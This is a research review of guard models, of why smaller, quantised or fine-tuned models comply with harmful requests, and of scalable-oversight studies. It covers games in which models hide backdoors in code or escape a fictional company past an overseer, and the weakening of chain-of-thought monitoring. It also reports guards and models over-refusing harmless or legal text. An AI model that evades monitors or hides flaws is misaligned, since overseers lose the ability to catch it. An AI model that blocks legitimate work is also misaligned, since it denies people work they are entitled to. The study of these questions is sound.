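Increasing the guard's size from 0.6B to 8B parameters changes its score by about 5 points at most, while changing its mode shifts the score by 12 to 15 points, in opposite directions on ToxicChat and Aegis. The smallest guard in the better mode for each benchmark outscores the largest guard in the worse mode by 9 points on ToxicChat and 15 on Aegis.

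The same choice determined which guard ranked first in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark. They counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which gave the guard a recall of 84%. Counting it as safe lowers recall to 47% and moves the guard from first place to tenth. Precision rises from 69% to 89%, which implies that the false-positive rate falls from 46% to about 7%.

That second setting allows a fairer comparison with the largest guard in the benchmark, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS Safeguard, which also flagged about 7% of safe texts. At this setting, the 4B guard caught 47% of unsafe texts, compared with 25% for the 20B guard, a lead of 22 points instead of the 59 in the published ranking.

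A confidence threshold that works on one kind of text may not work on another. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had a guard decide only the cases where its confidence met a threshold and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. They set the threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases in their development data, but on three new benchmarks it decided only 34% to 42%. Extra training to match its confidence to its accuracy raised this to between 73% and 78%.

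### What counts as unsafe

Harsh and colleagues tested 14 guards, from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, on 79,331 English texts, by far the largest sample here. They found a correlation of 0.21 between recall and the logarithm of size, with a p-value of 0.48. They conclude that larger is not safer and describe an "inverse correlation" between size and detection, but the correlation they report is positive. With so few guards, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.36 to 0.67, so larger guards could be somewhat worse or a good deal better. The guards also differ in much besides size. One of the smallest is a politeness classifier, and another detects only hate speech.

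The labels are another difficulty. All the safe texts and nearly three-quarters of the unsafe ones come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, in which an automatic system had scored texts for toxicity from 0 to 1. Harsh and colleagues called a text unsafe if it scored above 0.5, then tried other cut-offs. The leading guards kept the same ranking on recall, but F1 was less stable.

| Toxicity cut-off | Share of texts unsafe | F1, Qwen3Guard 4B | F1, Llama Guard 4 12B |
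|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 82 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 76 | 47 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 49 | 51 |

The 4B guard is more than 40 points ahead of a guard three times its size at the lowest cut-off and slightly behind it at the highest, even though both guards' verdicts on every text stayed the same. Four different guards had the highest F1 at one or more of the five cut-offs tested.

A low score can also mean that a guard was trained to a different policy from the one the test applies. Llama Guard 4 caught over 90% of the unsafe texts in two collections of harmful requests, but only 22% of those in RealToxicityPrompts. By topic, it caught 81% of violent texts and 12% of profane ones. Someone running a school chatbot would want the profanity flagged, whereas someone worried about help with violence may not care. GPT-OSS Safeguard came 13th of 14 in this benchmark but had a respectable F1 of 87.0 on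 the prompts in *TRACE*. It judges text against a policy that the user supplies, so its score depends partly on how well someone has written that policy. (Guards can fare differently again when the policy consists of rules specific to an industry.)

### Training data and familiar tests

Two guards of the same size can score further apart than a small guard and a large one. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and the larger version of Llama Guard 3 were both built from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In Wu and colleagues' test, Nemotron scored 86.0 on prompts and 77.7 on reasoning traces, compared with 73.1 and 63.1 for Llama Guard. Training also let a very small guard match a much larger one. The 0.6B version of YuFeng-XGuard, trained on 2.8 million examples, scored slightly higher on reasoning traces than the 8B Qwen3Guard, trained on 1.19 million. Wu and colleagues caution that the quality of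 the examples and the training method, as well as the number of examples, may explain such differences.

Pham and colleagues come closest to directly comparing the effects of training and model size. They took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote each in several forms, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an agent using tools. They trained three sizes of Qwen3Guard on the rewritten cases and tested them on agent logs and on cases that came with their own written policies, two kinds of input that ordinary guards handle poorly. The table shows their F1 scores.

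| Guard | Agent logs (ATBench) | Agent logs with a policy (PolicyGuardBench) | Other cases with a policy (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, before | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard 4B | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| UniGuard 8B | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |

Training the 0.6B guard on the right kinds of input added between 18 and 61 points, and then making it 13 times larger added at most one more point. On DynaBench, the 4B guard led the 0.6B guard by almost 14 points before training, and training eliminated that lead.

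These results do not fit well with the pattern in *TRACE*, because agent logs are at least as hard to judge as reasoning traces and size barely helped. Training all three sizes on the same 1,000 synthetic cases may have limited them equally. The guards had room to improve on PolicyGuardBench, where GPT-5.2 scored 81.8. Adding training examples built from that benchmark's own policies raised the 0.6B guard from 64.8 to 70.3, a bigger gain than any from size.

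If a guard was trained on material that resembles the test, its score may overstate how well it performs on other prompts. Young divided his prompts into 1,300 from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate guard overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that it had learned the public benchmarks too closely, but says he can't prove it. Llama Guard 3 1B fell by only 9.9 points, and Llama Guard 3 8B by 26.2.

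The two sets aren't equivalent, though. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through loses accuracy on the new set even if it works just as well as before. Young's totals imply that Llama Guard 3 8B caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of its apparent drop comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard did detect less, catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts but around a third of the new ones. Young also wrote the new prompts himself, partly in styles he expected to succeed, so they may be harder than the prompts most guards receive.

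Wang and Li take the opposite side on size. They built their guard from a 14-billion-parameter model and argue that a large language model handles complex cases better than small BERT-style classifiers, a common type of encoder. Their guard has the highest average F1 in their tables, with 87.1 on English prompts and 88.5 on English responses, where the best rival averages 80.5. (They describe the quantised version as a 3.3B model, but quantisation doesn't remove any parameters.)

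Much of the lead on responses comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where their guard scored 95.4 and the next best scored 70.5. On two of the other three benchmarks, it was slightly behind the best rival. Such an uneven lead seems more likely to come from a close match between the guard's training and SafeRLHF's labels than from a general benefit of size. The rival guards also come from other developers and differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate size. The same tables include different sizes of Qwen3Guard, which share a developer, and the 8B version's average is within a point of the 4B version's in every language and mode listed.

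### Guards that reason

Another way to make a guard more powerful is to have it reason before it decides. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested whether this improves accuracy by training two versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 conversations. One version was trained to write out its reasoning before its verdict, and the other to give only the verdict. Over three training runs each, average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With T5, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.0 to 73.0.

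The written reasoning rarely affected the decision. When Na had the reasoning guard regenerate its reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only about 5% of inputs. Signals inside the model also indicated the final verdict early in the reasoning, and the model's apparent confidence stayed the same to the end.

Na then trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on the same conversations. Its average F1 was 82.9. GuardReasoner, a published reasoning guard, scored 82.1 at 1B and 82.5 at 3B, and WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, scored 82.0. The scores differ by less than one point across an 18-fold range of sizes. The encoder comes from a newer generation of models, which may have helped it. Na claims only that a small guard is sufficient for these tests.

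The gap was much wider at a strict threshold. When Na allowed each guard to flag only 1% of harmless texts, the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so its scores barely separated the clearest cases from the rest. Strict thresholds matter most for a guard on a strong model, where false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections.

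Na acknowledges that the standard benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. They consist of prompts, responses and refusals, most of which fit in a 512-token window. They include no long reasoning traces, the inputs on which size made the most difference to the better guards in *TRACE*. Na also extends the conclusion to 3B guards, but the controlled comparison was at 1.2B, and a larger guard might make better use of its reasoning.

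### Detecting a hazard and describing it

A guard may also have to explain what is wrong, so that the governed model can find a safer way to do the task. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on guards for household robots. The guard sees an image of a room and a proposed action, such as watering a plant above a power strip. It has to decide whether the action is risky and, if so, name the hazard. The table gives accuracy for general-purpose Qwen3-VL models on 329 photographs of real scenes and 563 synthetic images. The scores for naming the hazard cover only cases where the model correctly detected a risk.

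| Qwen3-VL | Risky or not, real | Hazard named, real | Risky or not, synthetic | Hazard named, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 47.2% | 5.9% | 59.4% | 27.4% |
| 4B | 47.3% | 10.5% | 58.3% | 48.6% |
| 8B | 49.1% | 14.4% | 67.7% | 32.4% |
| 32B | 49.7% | 24.6% | 71.8% | 48.8% |
| 235B (22B active) | 49.5% | 26.7% | 71.3% | 51.2% |

On the real photographs, a model more than 100 times larger was hardly better at detecting risk but more than four times as likely to name the hazard. The detection scores are close to chance, so they don't show that detecting risk is easy for a small model. General-purpose models tended to call almost everything risky. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best detection score on these photographs, wrongly flagged 83% of the harmless scenes. On the synthetic images, detection improved with size by about 12 points, and naming the hazard improved by twice as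 much. Four people who judged a sample of the real photographs were right about risk 86% of the time.

Choi and colleagues then trained 2B and 4B versions of the same model on 15,100 pairs of images and actions. On the real photographs, the trained 4B guard judged correctly whether there was a risk 54.3% of the time, better than the untrained 235B model. But it named the hazard in 14.6% of the cases it detected, compared with 26.7% for the larger model. Training therefore made up for small size in judging whether there was a risk, but not in naming the hazard.

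A guard's description of a risk matters if the robot has to act on it. In a simulated home, Choi and colleagues gave planning models the output of various guards and checked whether the planners chose the precaution that human annotators had specified. They chose it 90.4% of the time when the guard had correctly identified both the type of risk and the hazard, 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong, and 28.4% when both were wrong.

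## Small, compressed and fine-tuned models under a guard

A guard that screens prompts catches the same harmful requests and wrongly blocks the same harmless ones whichever model is behind it, but models differ in how many of the caught requests they would have answered. If a model answers a share *p* of harmful requests and the guard catches a share *c* of those, the share still answered is *p*(1 − *c*). With *c* at 80%, a model that answers 60% of harmful requests unguarded drops to 12%, and a model that answers 2% drops to 0.4%. Both are 80% reductions, but the first is a drop of 48 percentage points and the second a drop of 1.6.

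A small deployment can have a higher *p* than a frontier one for three reasons. The model may have had less safety training, or less capacity to learn from it. Someone may have compressed it to fit a device. Or a business may have fine-tuned it by training it further on examples of the business's own work. Fine-tuning is attractive because a small fine-tuned model can outperform a large general one on a specific task (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024, *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*).

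### Smaller models from the same family

*ThinkSafe* (2026) gives harmful-response rates for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, measured before the extra safety training the paper proposes. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses. The last column shows how often each model refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Qwen3 | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
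| 0.6B | 68.4% | 66.5% | 52.8% | 5.2% |
| 1.7B | 52.7% | 36.1% | 51.1% | 1.2% |
| 4B | 38.2% | 8.3% | 43.0% | 0.8% |
| 8B | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% |

Larger models gave fewer harmful answers on all three test sets. From the smallest model to the largest, the rate fell by 93% on StrongReject but by only 27% on WildJailbreak, which contains jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals). A guard on the 8B model could therefore prevent harmful answers to at most about 4% of prompts like those in StrongReject, or about 38% of prompts like those in WildJailbreak. The 0.6B model also refused harmless prompts more often than any other model, so it was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, not just more willing to answer.

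The test set-up also affects measured compliance. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 8B complied with 3.1% of 288 harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar set, AdvBench. The 14B and 32B versions complied with 1.4% and 2.1%. These rates amount to nine, four and six requests, too few to show a trend with model size. Cao and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step thinking, stopped answers at 128 tokens and used different judges, any of which might help explain why their rate for the 8B model is far below the 35% in the table.

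In StableLM 2, an older model family, the failure rate fell steeply with size. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that two 1.6B versions failed on 76% and 61% of direct harmful requests, compared with 19% for the 12B version.

Google's Gemma 3 shows the opposite. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested it with new harmful prompts generated from records of real incidents, so the prompts could not have appeared in any model's training data. The share of unsafe answers was 6.2% at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. On older, fixed test sets, the gap between the 1B and 27B models was only 1.1 points, because nearly every model scores close to the maximum on them. The 1B model refuses in the example that the paper prints, which is some evidence that its lower rate doesn't come from an inability to do what the prompts asked. *SafeRBench*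 (2025) suggests an explanation for such reversals. It found that safety improved with size at first, but that still larger models could become too helpful and treat a harmful request as legitimate.

Differences between model families are often larger than differences between sizes. On 300 harmful prompts in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), Mistral 7B complied with 91%, Gemma 2 9B with 12%, Gemma 3 4B with 7% and Llama 3.2 3B with at most 3%. A guard would therefore have far fewer harmful answers to block from the 3B Llama than from the 7B Mistral. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found more variation between families than within them, and attributes this to safety training. Even where larger models do better, size may not be the cause. *Code Red!* (2025) found that larger models gave fewer harmful answers to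 programming requests, but notes that organisations able to train very large models can probably also afford more safety work.

### Distillation and quantisation

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and it can pass on skills without refusals. DeepSeek used it to turn small Llama and Qwen models into reasoning models. *ThinkSafe* reports that the distilled 8B model gave harmful answers to 54% of StrongReject prompts, compared with 4.5% for Qwen3 8B. Cao and colleagues found that the distilled 8B Llama complied with 44% of their harmful requests, while Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7%. But they also note that Alibaba distilled Qwen3 8B from larger Qwen3 models. So distillation doesn't always remove refusals, and the outcome probably depends on whether the training material includes them.

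Quantisation has less predictable effects. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared compressed copies of six models with their originals. AWQ and GPTQ are two common ways to reduce weights to 4 bits. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model refused harmful requests.

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 | −68.2 |
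| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 | −12.3 |

A standard measure of text quality rose by about 8 points in the two 1B copies and stayed the same or fell by less than 1.5 points in the other four. A developer who checked only text quality would have approved a model that had lost most of its refusals. The results also depended heavily on the method. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format that many people use on laptops, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in every model tested, as measured by an AI judge.

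Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, also found a larger effect on a smaller model. With a simple 4-bit method, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3 1.7B fulfilled on the SORRY-Bench test rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. The 4B version's share rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, a difference of 13 requests out of 300 that could be chance. With AWQ, the 1.7B model's rate rose by less than 4 points and the 4B model's fell by about as much. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) likewise reports, from a review of earlier work, that smaller models' safety varies more between quantisation methods.

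Compression can make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and preregistered the main tests. On 400 jailbreak prompts, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Compression had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5 3B in a different test, where Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. The 4-bit copy went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

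Kaya then scrambled the rounding errors from quantisation, keeping their overall size the same. The scrambled errors had almost no effect on average, whereas doubling or halving the real ones changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore comes from the particular pattern of rounding, which can't be inferred from the number of bits. Knowing the quantisation method isn't enough to predict the effect either. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused far less than its original, but Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no clear shift, although the prompts and software were different. A developer therefore has to compare each compressed copy with its own original.

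### Willing but unable

A model may be willing to help with a harmful request but unable to do so. The quantised 1.7B model is the clearest case. Agnihotri and colleagues counted 42% of its SORRY-Bench answers as incoherent because they kept repeating the same phrases, up from 3% before quantisation. Asked for the meanest possible insult, it wrote sentence after sentence about "insinuating". The AI judge still scored 77.6% of its answers as fulfilling the request. These two figures add up to more than 100%, so roughly a fifth or more of its answers were both incoherent and scored as fulfilling the request.

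After quantisation, at most 58% of the answers were both harmful and coherent, compared with 54% to 57% before. Coherent help can therefore account for no more than about 4 points of the 21-point rise in harmful compliance. The same model's score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%, so it would probably also be less useful to someone who wanted malicious code.

Most of the rates in this section measure a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. The judges used by Cao and colleagues, for example, counted any substantive attempt as compliance, even a partial one. A useless recipe for explosives then counts the same as a working one, so these rates overstate how much harm a guard prevents on a very weak model. But even a weak model can still cause harms that take little skill, such as abuse or crude hate speech.

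### After harmless fine-tuning

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data was harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) recounts that they and later groups found that about 100 harmless examples can do severe damage.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect across several model sizes. They trained each model on 1,600 examples with LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Three of the five datasets contained general instructions or coding requests with answers. The other two were GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They repeated each run three times. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, using averages calculated from their results for individual runs.

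| Model | Before | After general or coding data | Range over nine runs | After GSM8K or MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 27.4% | 23–34% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 18.8% | 10–36% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 17.1% | 13–22% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 30B (3B active) | 0.7% | 17.9% | 11–22% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 43.7% | 34–59% | 0.7% |

Among the Qwen3 models, the 8B ended up worst, while the 14B and 32B differed little. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) shows a similar pattern after fine-tuning on one of the same general datasets. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.30, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.20 and Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.22. In Cao and colleagues' results, the two 8B models differ more from each other than Qwen3 8B does from Qwen3 32B.

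The training data mattered more than model size. Fine-tuning on narrow tasks left refusals almost intact in these five models, except that OLMo 2 13B went from complying with 1% of harmful requests to between 24% and 36% after training on the mathematics problems. Adjusting all the weights weakened refusals more than using LoRA did, and Qwen3 8B complied with between 41% and 71% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on the general and coding data.

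Results also vary by chance between runs. Three runs of the 14B model on the same coding data ended at 10%, 13% and 36%, so a safety test of one fine-tuned copy is weak evidence about another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found much less damage when models trained on their own answers to the same questions, which suggests that unfamiliar material causes most of the damage.

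Fine-tuning can undo the protection a guard adds. If a guard caught 80% of the harmful requests that a model would answer, the average fine-tuned Qwen3 8B would still comply with 5.5% of harmful requests, more than the original did without a guard. The real figure may be lower, because fine-tuned models also answer blatant requests that a guard should catch easily. After training on one of the general datasets, Llama 3.1 8B gave a step-by-step plan when asked how to rob a bank.

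The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted probes to the original models and applied them, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions. When the probe used activations from the last token of the user's request, it missed at most 3% of harmful requests, even in models that complied with most of them. When it used activations from just before the start of the answer, it missed a median of 39% in models whose refusals had weakened. A developer may therefore be able to keep the same probe after fine-tuning if it uses activations from the last token of the request. The probes did less well on requests from sources they hadn't been fitted to.

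### The same guard on different models

Few studies put one guard on several governed models and report harmful answers with and without it, and no published one seems to compare models of very different sizes. Naik and colleagues kept their guard fixed across six models, as described earlier, but measured an overall score for agents.

The closest test covers a narrow range of model sizes. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) put a guard with only 15 million parameters in front of seven quantised models, of 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters, running on phones. Without the guard, three of the models (Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM 2.5) gave unsafe responses to more than 80% of direct harmful requests. On average, the guard removed at least 87% of unsafe responses. For a model that answers 80% of harmful requests, a cut of that size would lower the rate to about 10%, a drop of 70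 percentage points. For Qwen3 32B before fine-tuning, the same cut would lower the rate by less than 2 points. Both test sets contained only harmful requests, so the false alarm rate comes from separate data, on which the guard wrongly blocked 2.9% of acceptable prompts.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports full counts for a guard called Jev on a single governed model.

| Harmful prompts | Answered without guard | Answered with guard | Absolute cut | Proportional cut |
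|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 349 of 520 | 2 of 520 | 66.7 points | 99.4% |
| XSTest, unsafe half | 178 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 81.5 points | 91.6% |
| Both | 527 of 720 | 17 of 720 | 70.8 points | 96.8% |

The guard did better on AdvBench in proportional terms and better on XSTest in absolute terms, because the model answered more of the XSTest prompts without the guard. It also blocked 24 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. For this model, that seems a small drawback compared with preventing 510 harmful answers. A model that answered only 2% of the harmful prompts would have given about 14 harmful answers, and the guard would have blocked the same 24 safe prompts.

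### Guards in specialised fields

Small models are often used in a single field, and a general guard may not cover that field's rules. The guard may miss a breach that only a lawyer would notice, or block an ordinary question about money laundering from a bank's compliance officer.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on this problem. (The benchmark is separate from the PolyGuard guard models in the previous section.) They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. AI models then wrote examples that broke each rule and examples on the same topic that complied with it, so a guard that reacts to technical vocabulary alone will do badly.

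The table shows results for finance and law. The shares of safe text flagged are approximate. They were calculated from the published recall and F1 scores, assuming that half the texts were safe, because Kang and colleagues describe the data as balanced.

| Guard | Finance: unsafe caught | Finance: safe flagged | Law: unsafe caught | Law: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 83% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
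| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 45% | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 49% | 49% | 49% | 73% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 77% | 1% | 64% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 86% | 4% | 74% | 11% |
| Granite Guardian, 5B | 74% | 1% | 51% | 1% |

Llama Guard 2 caught most of the unsafe legal text because it flagged nearly all legal text, so a law firm that relied on it would have most of its legitimate work blocked. WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian distinguished safe legal text from unsafe. Kang and colleagues suggest that IBM trained or tuned its guards on the formal language of regulated businesses.

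They also conclude that larger guards are not reliably better. Averaged over all domains, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.485 at 1B and 0.423 at 8B, and Granite Guardian had 0.774 at 3B and 0.749 at 5B. The Llama comparison is weak evidence because the 1B guard flagged safe and unsafe text about equally often in every domain, as would a coin toss, which would score 0.5. The 8B guard was no better in finance and worse in law, but in cybersecurity it caught 70% of unsafe text and flagged only about 1% of safe text. The Granite comparison is more convincing, although the 5B guard flagged less of both safe and unsafe text in finance and law, so some of the gap may come from a stricter threshold for flagging.

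Training a guard on a field's own rules can help more than adding parameters. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, training a 0.6B guard on examples built from a benchmark's policies improved it more than any increase in size did. *POLY-GUARD* has no medical domain, but guards probably have similar trouble with medicine, because a pharmacist asking about lethal doses uses many of the same words as someone planning a poisoning.

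## When the governed model is more capable than its overseer

A gate that refuses payments above $100 works the same way no matter how capable the model is. An overseer that relies on judgement, whether a guard model, an AI judge or a person, has to recognise what is wrong with a piece of work, which often takes some of the same knowledge as doing it. If a model writes a database query that silently leaves out some customers, an overseer that would have made the same mistake will probably approve it. Layers that rely on judgement may therefore become less effective as the governed model improves.

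An overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the model it governs, because checking is sometimes much easier than doing. A child can check a finished sudoku that took an adult an hour to solve. How much less capable the overseer can be depends on the task and on whether the overseer avoids assuming that the more capable party is right.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people received answers from GPT-4 and were told that the model was usually but not always right. In one, participants researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, reading arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

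Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the model knows everything its overseer knows. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which the paper summarises, fits this account. In those experiments, adding a person typically lowered performance when the AI was better than the person and raised it when the person was better.

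### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how an overseer's chance of success changes with the capability gap in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which an attacker tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to stop the attacker. In each game, each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an attacker.

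The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which converts the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the attacker's is *A*, then

**P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))**

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If the attacker is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9.1%, so the odds against the overseer are 10 to 1. Those odds are about 3 to 1 for a 200-point gap and 100 to 1 for an 800-point gap.

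For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap in these ratings means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The stronger model may win oversight games more or less often than that, because one point of general ability may correspond to more or less than one point of skill in a given game.

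Engels and colleagues link the two ratings with a line that has three parts. Below some level of general ability *g*₁, a model can't play the game, and its game rating stays at a floor. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, the game rating rises with slope α, so each extra point of general ability adds α points to it. Above *g*₂, the model plays as well as anyone can, and its game rating stays at a ceiling.

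This shape was tested on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 is certain to win, because the opponent can then get only to 17, 18, 19 or 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are winning positions too. The models wrote programs to play the game. Their ratings followed the predicted shape, with some irregularities among the weaker models, and more intelligence didn't help once a model had found this strategy.

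An overseer on the floor plateau is ineffective, and improving it slightly may not help. An overseer on the ceiling plateau still beats a more capable opponent if perfect play by the overseer is enough to win. Oversight may therefore work across a large capability gap when the judgement is narrow and well defined, even if it would fail across the same gap when the judgement is open-ended.

### Why the four games differ

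Engels and colleagues then studied four games that resemble real oversight more closely. The last column gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against a target 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | What the attacker tries to do | Effect of general ability on overseers | Effect on attackers | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being voted out as the one secret killer among six players | Large gain | Smaller gain | 13.5% |
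| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | Gain | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a working flaw in a program | Small gain | Large gain | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Gain | Almost none | 9.4% |

These rates depend on how good each side is to begin with and how much each side gains from general ability. Debate favours the overseer because better judges were more accurate, while better debaters gained no advantage over their equally skilled opponents. But a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. In the other games, a random overseer would almost never win, so their rates can't be compared directly with Debate's.

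Wargames has the lowest rate, although its attackers gained almost nothing from general ability. That implies that escaping was much easier than preventing an escape, whichever models played. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated each game and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the rate may partly reflect the kinds of story that Gemini tends to write. (It kept adding the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, who appeared in 12% of the games.)

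Backdoor Code looks the most worrying, because attackers gained far more from general ability than overseers did. In this game, an attacker's program had to pass its ordinary tests, give a wrong output on one chosen input and get past the overseer's review. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their flaws worked. Among the flaws that worked, those from stronger attackers were no harder to detect, at least for the models tested.

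The 10% for Backdoor Code is also an extrapolation, obtained by extending the fitted lines to a stronger attacker than any in the experiment. In the games actually played, even the strongest attackers won only about half the time against the weakest overseers.

### Chains of overseers

If a model is too capable for one overseer to manage, several overseers might manage it in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole process succeeds is the product of the chances for each step.

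In a hypothetical example, the target is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability. Each point of general ability is worth one point in the game for either side, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an attacker of equal general ability.

| Links | General gap per link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
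| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

More links make each gap smaller but add more places where the chain can break, so the best number here is four. If attackers have the advantage at equal ability, a single link is best. The rates in the previous table assume the best number of links for each game, and they generally fall as the overall gap widens.

These rates depend on strong assumptions. The fitted lines must continue beyond the models tested without reaching a ceiling. The links must fail independently, which seems doubtful if successive models learn from similar data and share blind spots. Winning a game must also make the next model trustworthy enough to act as an overseer, although catching one hidden flaw does not establish that a model will never hide another. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may depend on one another and that their attackers were only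 following instructions to misbehave. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The differences between the games are more useful than the rates, because they suggest designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the attacker does.

### Reading the governed model's reasoning

An overseer with better evidence can make up for some of a capability gap. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A plan written in plain language is usually easier to judge than a long series of actions whose purpose the overseer has to infer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an ICML 2026 paper, found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

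The approach works only if the written reasoning includes whatever matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, recommended investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other methods, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, presents evidence of this fragility and reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

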